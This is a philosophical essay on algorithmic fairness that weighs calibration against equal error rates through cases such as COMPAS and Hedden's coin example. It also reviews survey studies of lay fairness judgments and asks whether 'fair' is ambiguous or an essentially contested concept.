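### Fair predictors without calibration

Loi and Heitz argue that fairness requires calibration only in some settings. They stipulate that unfairness means wrongful discrimination, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. Roughly, someone discriminates by treating one person worse than another because of membership in a socially salient group. It must also be true either that many acts of that type would leave the group's members worse off, or that the act is motivated by hostility toward them or a belief that they are inferior.

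Their first example is a film recommender whose scores are calibrated for women, such as Ann, but not for men, such as Bob. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1, and skipping it is worth 0. If p is the chance of enjoying a film, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so Ann and Bob should each watch any film with a chance above 0.5. When the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film, counting those she skips. Bob follows the same rule with miscalibrated scores, so he watches some films he was likely to dislike and skips others he would have enjoyed. Equal error rates wouldn't protect him. Suppose the recommender makes bad recommendations to men and women equally often, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women have a 40% chance. Each mistake then loses the men 0.8 on average and the women only 0.2.

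In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge starts with a calibrated risk score and uses different cut-offs for men and women so that both have equal error rates. A flag then indicates a different likelihood of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, the detention of someone who would not have reoffended, and the average harm among such people is the same for men and women. Neither sex is worse off, so on their definition the judge does not discriminate.

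This result depends on whose harm the average includes. Loi and Heitz note that the equality can disappear if one averages over all defendants instead of only those who would not reoffend. With base rates of 51% and 39% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, as in the earlier table of two predictors, the court wrongly detains 14.7% of the first group and 18.3% of the second. ProPublica's measure and Amsterdam's differed in the same way. The judge is also a weak counterexample to Hedden, because the underlying score is calibrated and only the flags are not. Hedden mentions different cut-offs for different groups as a possible remedy for injustice. The example is a stronger objection to Long, who thinks fairness depends on the cut-offs.

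Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, concerns miscalibration that results from differing base rates. An example shows why somemight doubt that such miscalibration is unfair. Suppose an interviewer recommends 80% of the applicants who would do well in a job and 20% of those who would not, whichever of two groups they come from. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second would do well, 80% of her recommendations from the first group are right, but only 50% of those from the second. Her recommendation is better evidence about applicants from the first group, yet she treats all applicants alike and may not know who belongs to which group.

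This case reverses the coin case, because the predictor seems even-handed and satisfies equalized odds but violates sufficiency. Hedden could reply that the interviewer, unlike the coin predictor, isn't predicting as well as she could, since she ignores each group's base rate. But if she took base rates into account, she would be marking people down for their group, which is what many people mean by unfair treatment.

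Hedden discusses a similar conflict in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. He allows that this may be a real dilemma of fairness, though he would sooner give up the rule against using group membership than calibration. So two plausible demands still conflict even after the coin case rules out ten criteria. He concludes only that no statistical criterion is necessary "except perhaps" calibration.

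Fleisher offers more direct counterexamples. In one, a city must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Treatment is cheap, a missed case could poison a child, and Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. The city's program gives every house the maximum score of 10. Among houses that score 10, those owned by Black families are then more likely to have lead paint than those owned by white families, but every house gets treated and nobody has grounds to complain. In another, a college gives Black applicants higher scores than their chances of graduating justify, to redress past injustice. Fleisher thinks this is fair but acknowledges that many people disagree.

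Neither example is decisive, because neither score is really a prediction. The city's 10 is an instruction to treat the house, and the college's score combines a forecast with a policy. A defender of calibration could ask the college to keep its forecasts accurate and admit Black applicants at a lower cut-off. The same students would get in, and it is hard to see whether the change would remove any unfairness.

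### Error ratios and base rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends comparing groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives, a comparison that fails in the coin case. A court that wrongly detains many people in order to miss few reoffenders treats wrongful detention as the less serious mistake. If it does this only for Black defendants, it gives their liberty less weight. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

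In the coin example, such a gap arises even though no one weighs mistakes differently, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B with the same cut-off in both. This doesn't refute Hellman, who says that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not constitute it. As Fleisher describes her view of the COMPAS dispute, calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while error rates concern what we should do. On that account, we would expect both criteria to seem important.

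Benjamin Eva introduced base rate tracking in a 2022 paper. It requires the difference between groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The rationale is that only a matching difference between two groups can justify a difference in how a predictor treats them. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva holds that base rate tracking is at least necessary for fairness and that satisfying sufficiency is not enough.

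Sufficiency can hold even when risk scores exaggerate the difference between groups. In a hypothetical case, applicants from one district default 10% of the time and those from another 20%, whatever their race, but a lender gives them risk scores of 10% and 80%. Sufficiency holds because each score implies the same chance of default for Black and white applicants. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the second district, their default rates are 18% and 12%, but their average scores are 66% and 24%. A 6-point difference in default rates becomes a 42-point difference in scores. Base rate tracking rules this out. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that calibration within groups is a stronger condition than base rate tracking, so it rules this out too. Hedden suggests that fairness may require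 only sufficiency and that the rest of what calibration requires is a matter of accuracy, but the lender's exaggeration makes that hard to accept.

Base rate tracking also holds in the coin case, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. The case therefore leaves at least two candidate criteria, calibration and base rate tracking. Choosing between them requires a case in which base rate tracking holds and calibration fails. Hu reports such a case from Eva, in which an insurer scores drivers by their credit records and there are equal numbers of each of the four kinds of driver.

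| | Good credit (risk score 5%) | Bad credit (risk score 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk of young drivers | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Actual risk of old drivers | 2.5% | 5% |

Among drivers with a score of 5%, old drivers are safer than young ones, but among those with a score of 10%, they are riskier. Young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so the two failures of calibration cancel out. Eva concludes that the predictor is fair to both groups. Hu disagrees, because credit records don't predict the risk of young drivers, yet half of them get double the score of the other half. An old driver with good credit, whom the insurer treats as no safer than a riskier young driver, would probably not feel better on learning that old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low.

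Hu's objection seems right, at least for anyone who thinks fairness is owed to each driver. But Eva presented the case expecting readers to find the predictor fair. When careful people disagree about the same four numbers, the case can't supply the shared judgment that the method requires. A later paper, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, links base rate tracking to a well-known account of fairness to individuals and argues that group criteria are at least as good at detecting bias. That would bring the two views closer, but it would not help the old driver with good credit.

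### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher takes the many counterexamples to show that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness. He therefore reads the criteria as indicators, so a violation is only evidence of unfairness, which further facts can cancel or outweigh.

Suppose a score helps people judge whether they can repay a loan. We would expect a fair score to be calibrated for Black and white users. If the groups' repayment rates differ, we would also expect a fair score to have unequal error rates, so such a gap is not evidence about whether the score is fair. In the COMPAS case, Fleisher thinks that calibration is some evidence of fairness, but that the gap in false positive rates is stronger evidence against it, because detaining people needlessly is so serious.

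These two verdicts are hard to reconcile. Base rates differed in Florida too, so a fair and calibrated score would also have shown a gap there. Fleisher answers that the gap points to unequal rearrest rates, which themselves result from injustice, and that we should judge an algorithm together with the social system around it. It is reasonable to judge the two together, but Northpointe was not defending the combination.

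A court could equalise false positive rates by raising the scores of white defendants, which would harm them and help nobody. Long treats examples like this as a reason to doubt that the rates matter. Fleisher's account explains them differently, by treating unequal rates as evidence of a problem that can remain after the rates are equalised.

Hedden accepts much of this. A violation of one of the ten criteria may suggest, for instance, that a predictor relies on group membership or on a stand-in for it. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear cases each group has. In his own example, if 40 people were randomly assigned to two rooms of 20, the chance that all 20 people with the clearer coins would end up in the same room is about 1 in 69 billion. The case still works as a counterexample, because a predictor can be fair even if the situation is improbable.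 But anyone who found such figures in a real court would be right to suspect that something other than chance had produced them.

Hedden and Fleisher therefore disagree mainly about calibration. Both reject the view that each criterion defines a separate kind of fairness, and Fleisher argues against a version he calls contextualism, in which different criteria are necessary in different settings. One of his examples is a school that gives cash to pupils likely to drop out. Equal error rates for Black and white pupils seem right in that case. But if the school directs more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs, the rates will differ and the scheme may still be fair, although the setting is the same. He also thinks it odd to conclude that morality contains several kinds of fairness just because some simple statistics conflict.

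That second objection is a good one, and it applies directly to the argument that uses the theorems to draw a conclusion about the word "fair". Fleisher is "tempted to think" that the word has a single ordinary sense, but he says his account is compatible with several. He mentions three things the statistics could be evidence of: treatment under principles that nobody could reasonably reject, equality of opportunity, and satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Whether "fair" has one sense then depends on whether these are rival theories of one thing or descriptions of different things, and the evidence account leaves that open.

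### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Hedden calls his predictor "manifestly fair", but a critic may ask in which sense. He says he is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, not unfairness to groups, and with predictions more than decisions. ProPublica was worried about people going to jail, a consequence the coin predictions don't have. If "fair" means different things for predictions and decisions, the coin case may establish something only about predictions.

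Hedden has three replies. First, anyone who raises the objection concedes that the predictor is fair. Second, a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club mistakes a Black man for a member of staff. Third, we can attach rewards and penalties to the predictions without making them unfair to anyone because of their room.

We can test the third reply by adding a decision to the case. Suppose a tyrant locks up everyone the predictor flags, including 3 of the 10 people in room A whose coins would land tails and 4 of the 10 such people in room B. This would be monstrous, but it is hard to see it as prejudice against room B. The verdict stays the same when a decision is added, so it doesn't depend on a sense of "fair" that applies only to predictions.

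The verdict is less secure if we change the rooms instead. Suppose people stay in them for life, their children inherit their places, and every court, bank and employer relies on the labels. Close calls are still more common in room B, so its members repeatedly suffer more mistakes. Many people would now call the arrangement unfair to room B, even if nobody had planned it. Hedden would answer that any unfairness belongs to the society and not to the predictor. He may be right, but the verdict in the original case was clear because the case left out inheritance and repetition, which people have in mind when they complain about racial unfairness. The omission doesn't make his argument circular, but it limits his conclusion to what unequal error rates show on their own.

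Someone can call a predictor fair and the society around it unfair while using "fair" in one sense, just as people in the 1970s could call a test fair and its use unfair. Better evidence of two senses would be people who agree on the facts but disagree about whether the same thing is fair. Hu observes that these philosophers say they are judging different things: fairness to groups, fairness to individuals because of their group, fair procedure, or the absence of discrimination. Yet they answer one another's examples as if they shared a topic. Eva and Hu could perhaps both be right about the insurer, if its scores are fair to old drivers as a group but unfair to some of them individually. Those judgments would differ in who is being treated, but "fair" may mean the same in both.

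Hedden leaves open whether an algorithm's harmful effects on a disadvantaged group are unfair or wrong in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice between calling a complaint one of "fairness" or one of "justice" as a matter of terminology. A philosopher who classifies every complaint about error rates as one of justice can keep a single statistical requirement for fairness, but that wouldn't show that people who call those errors unfair are misusing the word.

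## What people judge to be fair in surveys and experiments

Eva and Hu disagreed about whether the insurer was fair even though they looked at the same four numbers, and philosophers are a small and unusual group of speakers. Since 2018, researchers have asked larger numbers of people about fairness criteria, many of them American crowd workers paid to fill in online surveys. The table lists patterns their answers could show and what each would favour.

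| Pattern of answers | What it would favour | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone picks the same criterion in every setting | Single-criterion reading | That criterion is the easiest to check |
| Choices vary with the setting | One context-sensitive concept, or several concepts | The settings differ in stakes or in how researchers display the numbers |
| Within one setting, people differ and keep to their choices | Several concepts, or one concept on which people hold different views | Self-interest or misunderstanding |
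| The same person endorses two criteria that conflict | Dilemma reading | The person hasn't noticed the conflict |
| Verdicts depend on why a gap exists, or a system that meets a criterion still seems unfair | Indicator reading | The person is judging something besides the predictions |

### Agreement on one criterion

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), which asked 100 crowd workers about predictions of reoffending and 100 about predictions of skin cancer. Participants saw ten invented people, with each person's race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. For each of up to 20 pairs of algorithms, they said which was more discriminatory and explained why.

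A program chose the questions from a pool of 9,262. Picking them at random would have taken at least 600 questions to identify one person's criterion. The program first gave a probability of 1/4 to each of four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. Suppose a participant says that algorithm 1 is more discriminatory, and that its flags are spread unevenly across the groups but its false negative rates are nearly equal. Demographic parity then becomes more probable as that person's criterion, and equal false negative rates become less probable. The program then picked the question that would best distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched to a criterion if its final probability was above 80%.

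A follow-up with 50 people per setting replaced demographic parity with two other criteria, equal false positive rates and an equal share of mistakes among unflagged people. No participant's judgments matched the second criterion.

| Criterion that matched the participant | Crime | Cancer | Crime, without demographic parity | Cancer, without demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | – | – |
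| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal false positive rates | – | – | 32% | 18% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| None | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Srivastava and colleagues found that most people's choices matched demographic parity in both the crime and cancer settings. They had predicted that most people would go by error rates for crime and by accuracy for cancer. Almost nobody's choices matched predictive parity, which Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS.

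This result gives some support to the view that fairness is a single criterion, though not the one Hedden defends. The support is limited because demographic parity was also the easiest criterion to check, since participants only had to count each algorithm's flags. To compare false negative rates, they first had to pick out the actual positives in each group, and with ten people divided by race and sex there might be only one or two. One participant matched with demographic parity complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", but didn't mention who did reoffend. Another wrote afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

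Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people per setting a menu showing the figures for all four criteria, to make the criteria other than demographic parity easier to use. In the crime setting, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity. In the cancer setting only 9 did, although Srivastava and colleagues report a majority.

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) used a different display and got a different result. Each of its 502 crowd workers compared two models for granting bail, shown as bar charts. One model equalised a first property between Black and white defendants but not a second, and the other model equalised the second but not the first. The properties were accuracy, the false positive rate (described as mistaken denial of bail), the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model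 ignored race. Some of the numbers came from COMPAS. For example, false positive rates were either 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants, or 35% for both groups.

About 55% of participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, while about 16% preferred equal accuracy. When participants chose between equal false positive rates and demographic parity, their preferences depended on which group was worse off under the unequal model. If white defendants were worse off, 47% preferred equal false positive rates and 16% preferred demographic parity. If Black defendants were worse off, participants showed no reliable preference.

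Harrison and colleagues suggest that the displays may explain why their result differs from that of Srivastava and colleagues. This is plausible because *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) found, with 80 participants, that changing the chart changed how fair people thought a predictor was. Preferences that depend on the chart in this way are poor evidence for what fairness requires.

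Harrison and colleagues also describe equal accuracy and equal false positive rates as impossible to achieve together, but the theorems don't imply this. Chouldechova's result concerns positive predictive value, not accuracy. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a predictor with a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and false negative rates of 34% and 35% would classify about 68% of each group correctly. The participants were therefore choosing between two properties that a designer can sometimes combine. They never had to choose between equal error rates and either calibration or predictive parity, the conflict at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

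### Answers that change with the setting

With demographic parity excluded, the answers Srivastava and colleagues collected did vary with the setting. Equal accuracy matched the answers of 28% of people in the cancer setting and nobody in the crime setting, while equal false negative rates matched those of 18% in the crime setting and nobody in the cancer setting.

They also asked people to choose between three algorithms on moral grounds. One was 99% accurate for men and 89% for women, another was 92% and 90%, and the third was 86% for both. People gave more weight to overall accuracy when the predictions concerned skin cancer or jail time than when they concerned flu or bail. This seems sensible, because the 86% algorithm is the least accurate for both women and men, and lost accuracy matters more when a mistake could kill someone.

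People seem to judge fairness differently again in hiring. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) describe an experiment by Sengewald and others on choosing candidates for interview. Participants thought systems designed for equalized odds or equal true positive rates were fairer than systems designed for demographic parity. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, cites Koene and colleagues, who similarly found no "unique, globally approved, definition of fairness".

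These results are evidence against the idea that people apply one statistical criterion everywhere, but they are as consistent with a single concept of fairness that depends on context as with several concepts. The studies also differed in their settings, displays, questions and participants, so setting alone may not explain the differences in their results.

### Disagreement within one setting

Disagreement among people judging the same case would be better evidence that "fairness" covers several concepts, and Harrison and colleagues found a lot of it. They ran twelve versions of their experiment (six pairs of properties, each tested with either group worse off) and found no reliable preference between the two models in nine of them. In each of those nine, at least 24% of participants favoured each model, and at least 9% "definitely" did.

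*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorts people into five clusters by the measures they wanted a job-matching system to do well on. Two clusters had no particular preference for fairness measures, and the other three disagreed about which mattered. Only one cluster tended to prioritize a measure related to demographic parity. K-means clustering, the method used, produces however many clusters the researcher asks for, so the five clusters don't show that there are five concepts of fairness, or even five distinct kinds of people.

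In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants who were not AI experts could choose among eight fairness measures or write their own. They chose equalized odds only 10 times. Measures of fairness to individuals, such as whether similar people get similar decisions, were popular. One participant said that group fairness "doesn't take that much priority because the individual fairness is what matters". Participants cannot express this view in surveys that offer only comparisons between groups.

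In a study of 109 science and engineering students in Zurich, Kandul and colleagues tested whether these differences are stable. The students read about an agency that coaches the unemployed people it predicts will find work afterward. They saw a two-by-two table for Black job seekers and another for white job seekers, answered control questions about false positives and false negatives, and chose one of four criteria for judging the agency's decisions.

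About half the students first answered guiding questions about who benefits from coaching (everyone who gets it, only those who then find work, or everyone whose outcome is predicted correctly) and whether people who would not find work deserve the same benefit as people who would. Their answers determined their criterion. The table gives the choices, calculated from Kandul and colleagues' counts. The last column gives the students' average rating of the agency's fairness, from 1 to 7, after they had worked out the figures for their criterion.

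| Criterion | Gap between groups | Chosen without guidance (of 54) | Chosen with guidance (of 55) | Later fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 5 points | 19 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Demographic parity | 21 points | 14 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Equal true positive rates | 9 points | 17 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Same share of whole group coached and finding work | 23 points | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

Without guidance, the students spread their choices over three criteria. Many then changed their choice after a few questions about benefit and desert. Part of this shift came from the design, because three of the six combinations of answers led to equal true positive rates. Even so, the ease with which choices changed suggests that the students shared a rough idea of fairness and were unsure what it implied for a table of numbers, rather than holding fixed and separate concepts. About 65% of the unguided students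 also expected their own choice to be the most common one, so most of them did not see it as a personal definition of fairness.

One row of Kandul and colleagues' published figures appears to be wrong. It gives the true positive rates as 78% for white job seekers and 69% for Black ones. Their other figures imply that these are the shares of coached people who found work, which predictive parity compares, and that the true positive rates are about 95% and 87%. ProPublica's reporters made the same kind of mistake with denominators, though here it may be only a slip in the article.

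Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions affected which facts about a defendant they thought a predictor could fairly use. This could mean that people with different politics have different concepts of fairness, or only that they have different opinions about crime and responsibility.

### Accepting more than one demand

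If the dilemma reading is right, a single person will feel drawn to both sides. Srivastava and colleagues could not have detected this, because their method assumes that each person follows one criterion. They describe an unmatched participant whose explanations moved from false negatives to accuracy within groups, and treat this as inconsistency. It might be, but a person who cared about both would also answer this way.

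Other methods allow for mixed views. Participants in *I think this is fair* could combine measures, and some did. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses 75 people's ratings of a model for organ transplants to estimate how much weight people give to each of three criteria. But the method produces one set of weights for the whole group, so an even split could mean that everyone cares about all three or that a different third of the group cares about each one.

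Harrison and colleagues had each participant rate two flawed models separately before seeing them side by side. Participants leaned towards calling 16 of the 24 models unbiased, but only one of them fair. In eight of the twelve versions of the experiment, most participants would have preferred a human judge to either model. This fits the dilemma reading, on which every available model is open to some objection. But many of the objections were not about conflicting criteria. About three-quarters of those who explained why they preferred a judge mentioned a judge's ability to decide case by case. One participant thought a judge could "take race out of the equation". A judge may be more attentive than a model, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human predictions.

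Harrison and colleagues presented people with trade-offs, and Kandul and colleagues told students the consequences of each kind of error. Neither team explained a theorem to participants and then asked whether the people disadvantaged by a trade-off still had a legitimate complaint. Doing so would test the dilemma reading most directly.

### Facts behind the numbers

Several studies found that people's fairness judgments depend on more than the gap between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people recruited through university mailing lists, student dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science. One question described two cancer tests, one trained only on patients of Race A and 88% accurate, the other trained only on patients of Race B and 78% accurate. There was three times as much data on Race A. Participants rated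 the fairness of three possible systems for use with everyone: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separately trained tests were equally good or when they knew nothing about those tests. When the separate tests differed, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference. Taken literally, this is strange, because 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Some people may have been rating how realistic each option was. Tong and colleagues also report that people accepted a difference more readily when it matched the imbalance in the data, but less readily when they blamed it on imbalanced data collection. These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Under either one, people judged the same gap more or less fair depending on its apparent cause,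 as the indicator reading predicts.

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) varied whether participants were told the race of loan applicants. Participants imagined two men who each wanted a $50,000 loan from a lender with only $50,000 to lend. They rated the fairness of three divisions: all of it to the man more likely to repay, half to each, or shares in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, for example, the proportional shares would be about $31,800 and $18,200. A group of 200 people who were not told the men's race rated the proportional division as fairer than the equal one at every pair of rates tested.

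A further 1,800 people were told that one man was Black and the other white, and they also preferred the proportional division overall. But when the rates were far apart, such as 90% and 10%, they rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if he was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", although it differs from calibration within groups. They compare it with two weaker rules: similar people should be treated similarly, and a worse applicant should never be favoured over a better one. The proportional division can satisfy all three, so its popularity doesn't show that people rejected the weaker rules. The experiment involves no predictions that turn out right or wrong, so it has no bearing on the choice between calibration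 and equalized odds.

A system can also satisfy a criterion and still seem unfair. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and also at most somewhat fair. One participant considered a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group, but said that 35% "still seems like a high error rate". Srivastava and colleagues' result is therefore limited evidence about fairness, because they asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, and a less discriminatory algorithm is not always fairer.

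The last column of the coaching table shows something similar. Everyone in that experiment rated the same decisions by the same agency, but students who had calculated a 5-point gap rated it 4.2 on average, while those who had calculated a 23-point gap rated it 2.5. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap affected the ratings and the choice of criterion did not. Their data can't really separate the two, because each criterion came with only one gap and the students had chosen their own criteria. But the students seem to have treated the gap as evidence of how fair the agency is.

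### Understanding and personal stakes

People can approve of a rule because they have misunderstood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained demographic parity to 147 Americans as a rule that a manager must follow, then asked them nine questions. One was whether the rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Participants answered an average of 6.2 questions correctly, compared with about four expected from guessing, since seven of the questions had only two possible answers. Those who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, while those who said they had used their own ideas instead averaged 4.9.

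In a second study, 349 people each saw one of four rules. The rule requiring equal false negative rates was the hardest to understand. People with low comprehension scores also tended to object less to the rule they had read. A survey that briefly explains a rule and then asks for approval may therefore overstate how acceptable the rule would be to people who understood it.

Misunderstanding can't explain all the disagreement. Most of Harrison and colleagues' participants could tell which conclusions followed from the charts, and 54% answered all three questions correctly on a standard test of quantitative reasoning. They were still divided on most of the pairs.

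Nearly all these people were judging decisions about somebody else. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports experiments in which participants received a model's decisions themselves. In one, neither the model's unequal treatment of groups nor its bias for or against a participant's own group reliably changed how fair the participant thought the model was. People who see mostly their own results may find it hard to notice a gap between groups that would be obvious in a chart.

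### From survey answers to the meaning of a word

Srivastava and colleagues hoped to identify the most suitable criterion for each setting by finding out which one people accept. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Majorities can be wrong about fairness, as they were when they supported segregation. If 80% of people choose demographic parity, that is evidence of their opinions, but a philosopher who thinks fairness requires calibration can reply that they are mistaken.

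Popular opinion is better evidence of what a word means than of what is right, because a word's meaning depends on how people use it. But a survey has to ask about fairness itself to show what people mean by "fair". Some of these surveys asked how fair a decision was, while others asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, which was morally more desirable, or which model people would choose. The same person can answer these questions differently. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, 81% of one group thought it fair when a model that ignored race granted bail to more Black than white defendants, but only 44% of that group would have used a model instead of a judge.

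People may also be judging different things. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers asked some participants how fair hiring or bail decisions were in their own country, separately from how fair an algorithm was. With only one rating, someone who thinks an algorithm is fair but the courts are unfair cannot report the two views separately.

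Even a careful survey that found lasting disagreement about one algorithm would not show whether people mean different things by "fair" or share a meaning and disagree about what satisfies it. A researcher could try to find out by describing two people, one who calls the algorithm fair because its scores are calibrated and one who calls it unfair because its error rates differ, and asking participants whether the two contradict each other. Participants who answered that both could be right would be treating "fair" as having more than one sense, or at least as applying to different aspects of the same algorithm.

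## Whether other words split in the same way

If survey participants answered that both speakers could be right about the algorithm, we would have learned only about the word "fairness". Some people use it to argue that value words in general cover several concepts, but they chose it because the theorems had made it famous, so we can infer little from it about "equality", "democracy" or "cruelty". We need to see how other words behave, including words that have nothing to do with values. We also need to specify what kind of split we are looking for, because a word can cover several things in different ways.

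### Ambiguity

Suppose two people argue about whether Ann is at the bank, one meaning the riverside and the other the place where she keeps her money. Once they notice that they mean different things, they have nothing left to argue about. So one test for ambiguity is to have both speakers restate their claims without the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

The ban would remove much of the disagreement over COMPAS. ProPublica would claim that the program flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend about twice as often as white ones, and Northpointe would claim that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Each could accept the other's claim. But they would still disagree about whether courts should keep using the scores, and whether the Black defendants had a complaint against the program or only against the circumstances behind the base rates. So pointing out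 an ambiguity would not have ended the argument, though the remaining disagreement doesn't prove that they shared a concept of fairness.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* calls the word "fair" ambiguous, citing affirmative action in higher education, which some people consider the only way to ensure fairness and others consider inherently unfair. This ambiguity is looser than that of "bank", because the two groups think they are contradicting each other and would still think so if they were given separate words.

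Ordinary ambiguity is more plausible between professions. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) collects uses of the word from law, philosophy, social science and the quantitative fields. A lawyer who asks whether a hearing was fair may mean whether the accused could see and answer the evidence. An engineer may call an allocation of network capacity fair if everyone gets an equal portion, or a portion in line with what they asked for. Mathematicians who study how to divide a cake use several fairness conditions. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share, proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the cake's value as they see it, and equitable if everyone assigns the same value to their own share.

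These three conditions are not equivalent. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Ann cares only about the chocolate, and Bob likes both halves equally. If Ann gets the chocolate and Bob gets the vanilla, she has 100% of what she values and he has 50%, so the division is envy-free and proportional but not equitable. If Ann then gives Bob a third of the chocolate, each has two-thirds of what they value, and all three conditions hold. The person cutting this cake therefore doesn't have to choose between definitions of fairness, which may be why these definitions haven't caused a public dispute like the one over COMPAS.

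Mulligan and colleagues think loose use of "fair" made the COMPAS debate needlessly confusing. They found similar trouble with "algorithm". To a computer scientist, it is a procedure precise enough to carry out with pencil and paper, while some communications scholars include the people who design, use and advertise it. A critic who calls the algorithm unfair may therefore be attacking the court's whole way of using scores, while the company defends a formula. Separating those senses removes part of the dispute. Since "algorithm" is a descriptive word, this kind of ambiguity isn't limited to evaluative words like "fair".

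The legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" also differ from calibration and equal error rates, although Wong uses them to describe the two sides' criteria in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms a protected group disproportionately without enough business need to justify it. Calibration may require disparate treatment if people with the same record have different risks in different groups.

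But once everyone agrees to discuss the same program, ambiguity explains little of the disagreement. Mulligan and colleagues themselves conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires in criminal justice, which is possible only if both were talking about fairness.

### Disputes that outlast the definitions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes words whose users understand one another's definitions but keep arguing. He imagines a championship with no points, judges or final match, in which the champions are the team that best plays a game like skittles. One team bowls mainly for speed and another mainly for direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". Both groups of supporters know what the other admires, and they keep trying to win each other over.

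Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it meets several conditions. People use it to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders of importance. What counts as achieving it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party knows that others apply the word by different criteria, and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie holds that no argument can resolve such disputes, but that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them.

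Much of this fits "fair". The word expresses approval, both sides of the COMPAS dispute knew each other's criteria, and American ideas about fair testing changed with the law and politics of the time. The ranking of parts fits less well. Gallie points out that nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has to give some weight to direction too. Flores and colleagues thought ProPublica's criterion was the wrong test for bias, rather than one that deserved less weight than their own.

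Gallie anticipated this objection, that people arguing over "the champions" may merely be confusing the best fast bowlers with the best straight bowlers, and so have no need to argue. He answers that the teams are competing for one title if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing how to play the game. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie's theory by making this condition central, although other interpreters play it down. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, also keeps the condition when applying the theory to arguments among medical educators about "competence" and "professionalism".

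Fair prediction has no obvious exemplar, because there is no past predictor that everyone admires. The best candidate is an imaginary predictor that never makes a mistake. It satisfies both calibration and equalized odds, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute could accept it, and each could claim that its own criterion preserves what was best about it once mistakes are unavoidable. Someone who wants demographic parity could not accept it if base rates differ. This suggests that calibration and equalized odds are rival versions of one ideal and that demographic parity belongs to another. It is only a suggestion, because Gallie's exemplar was a real achievement that people had tried to imitate.

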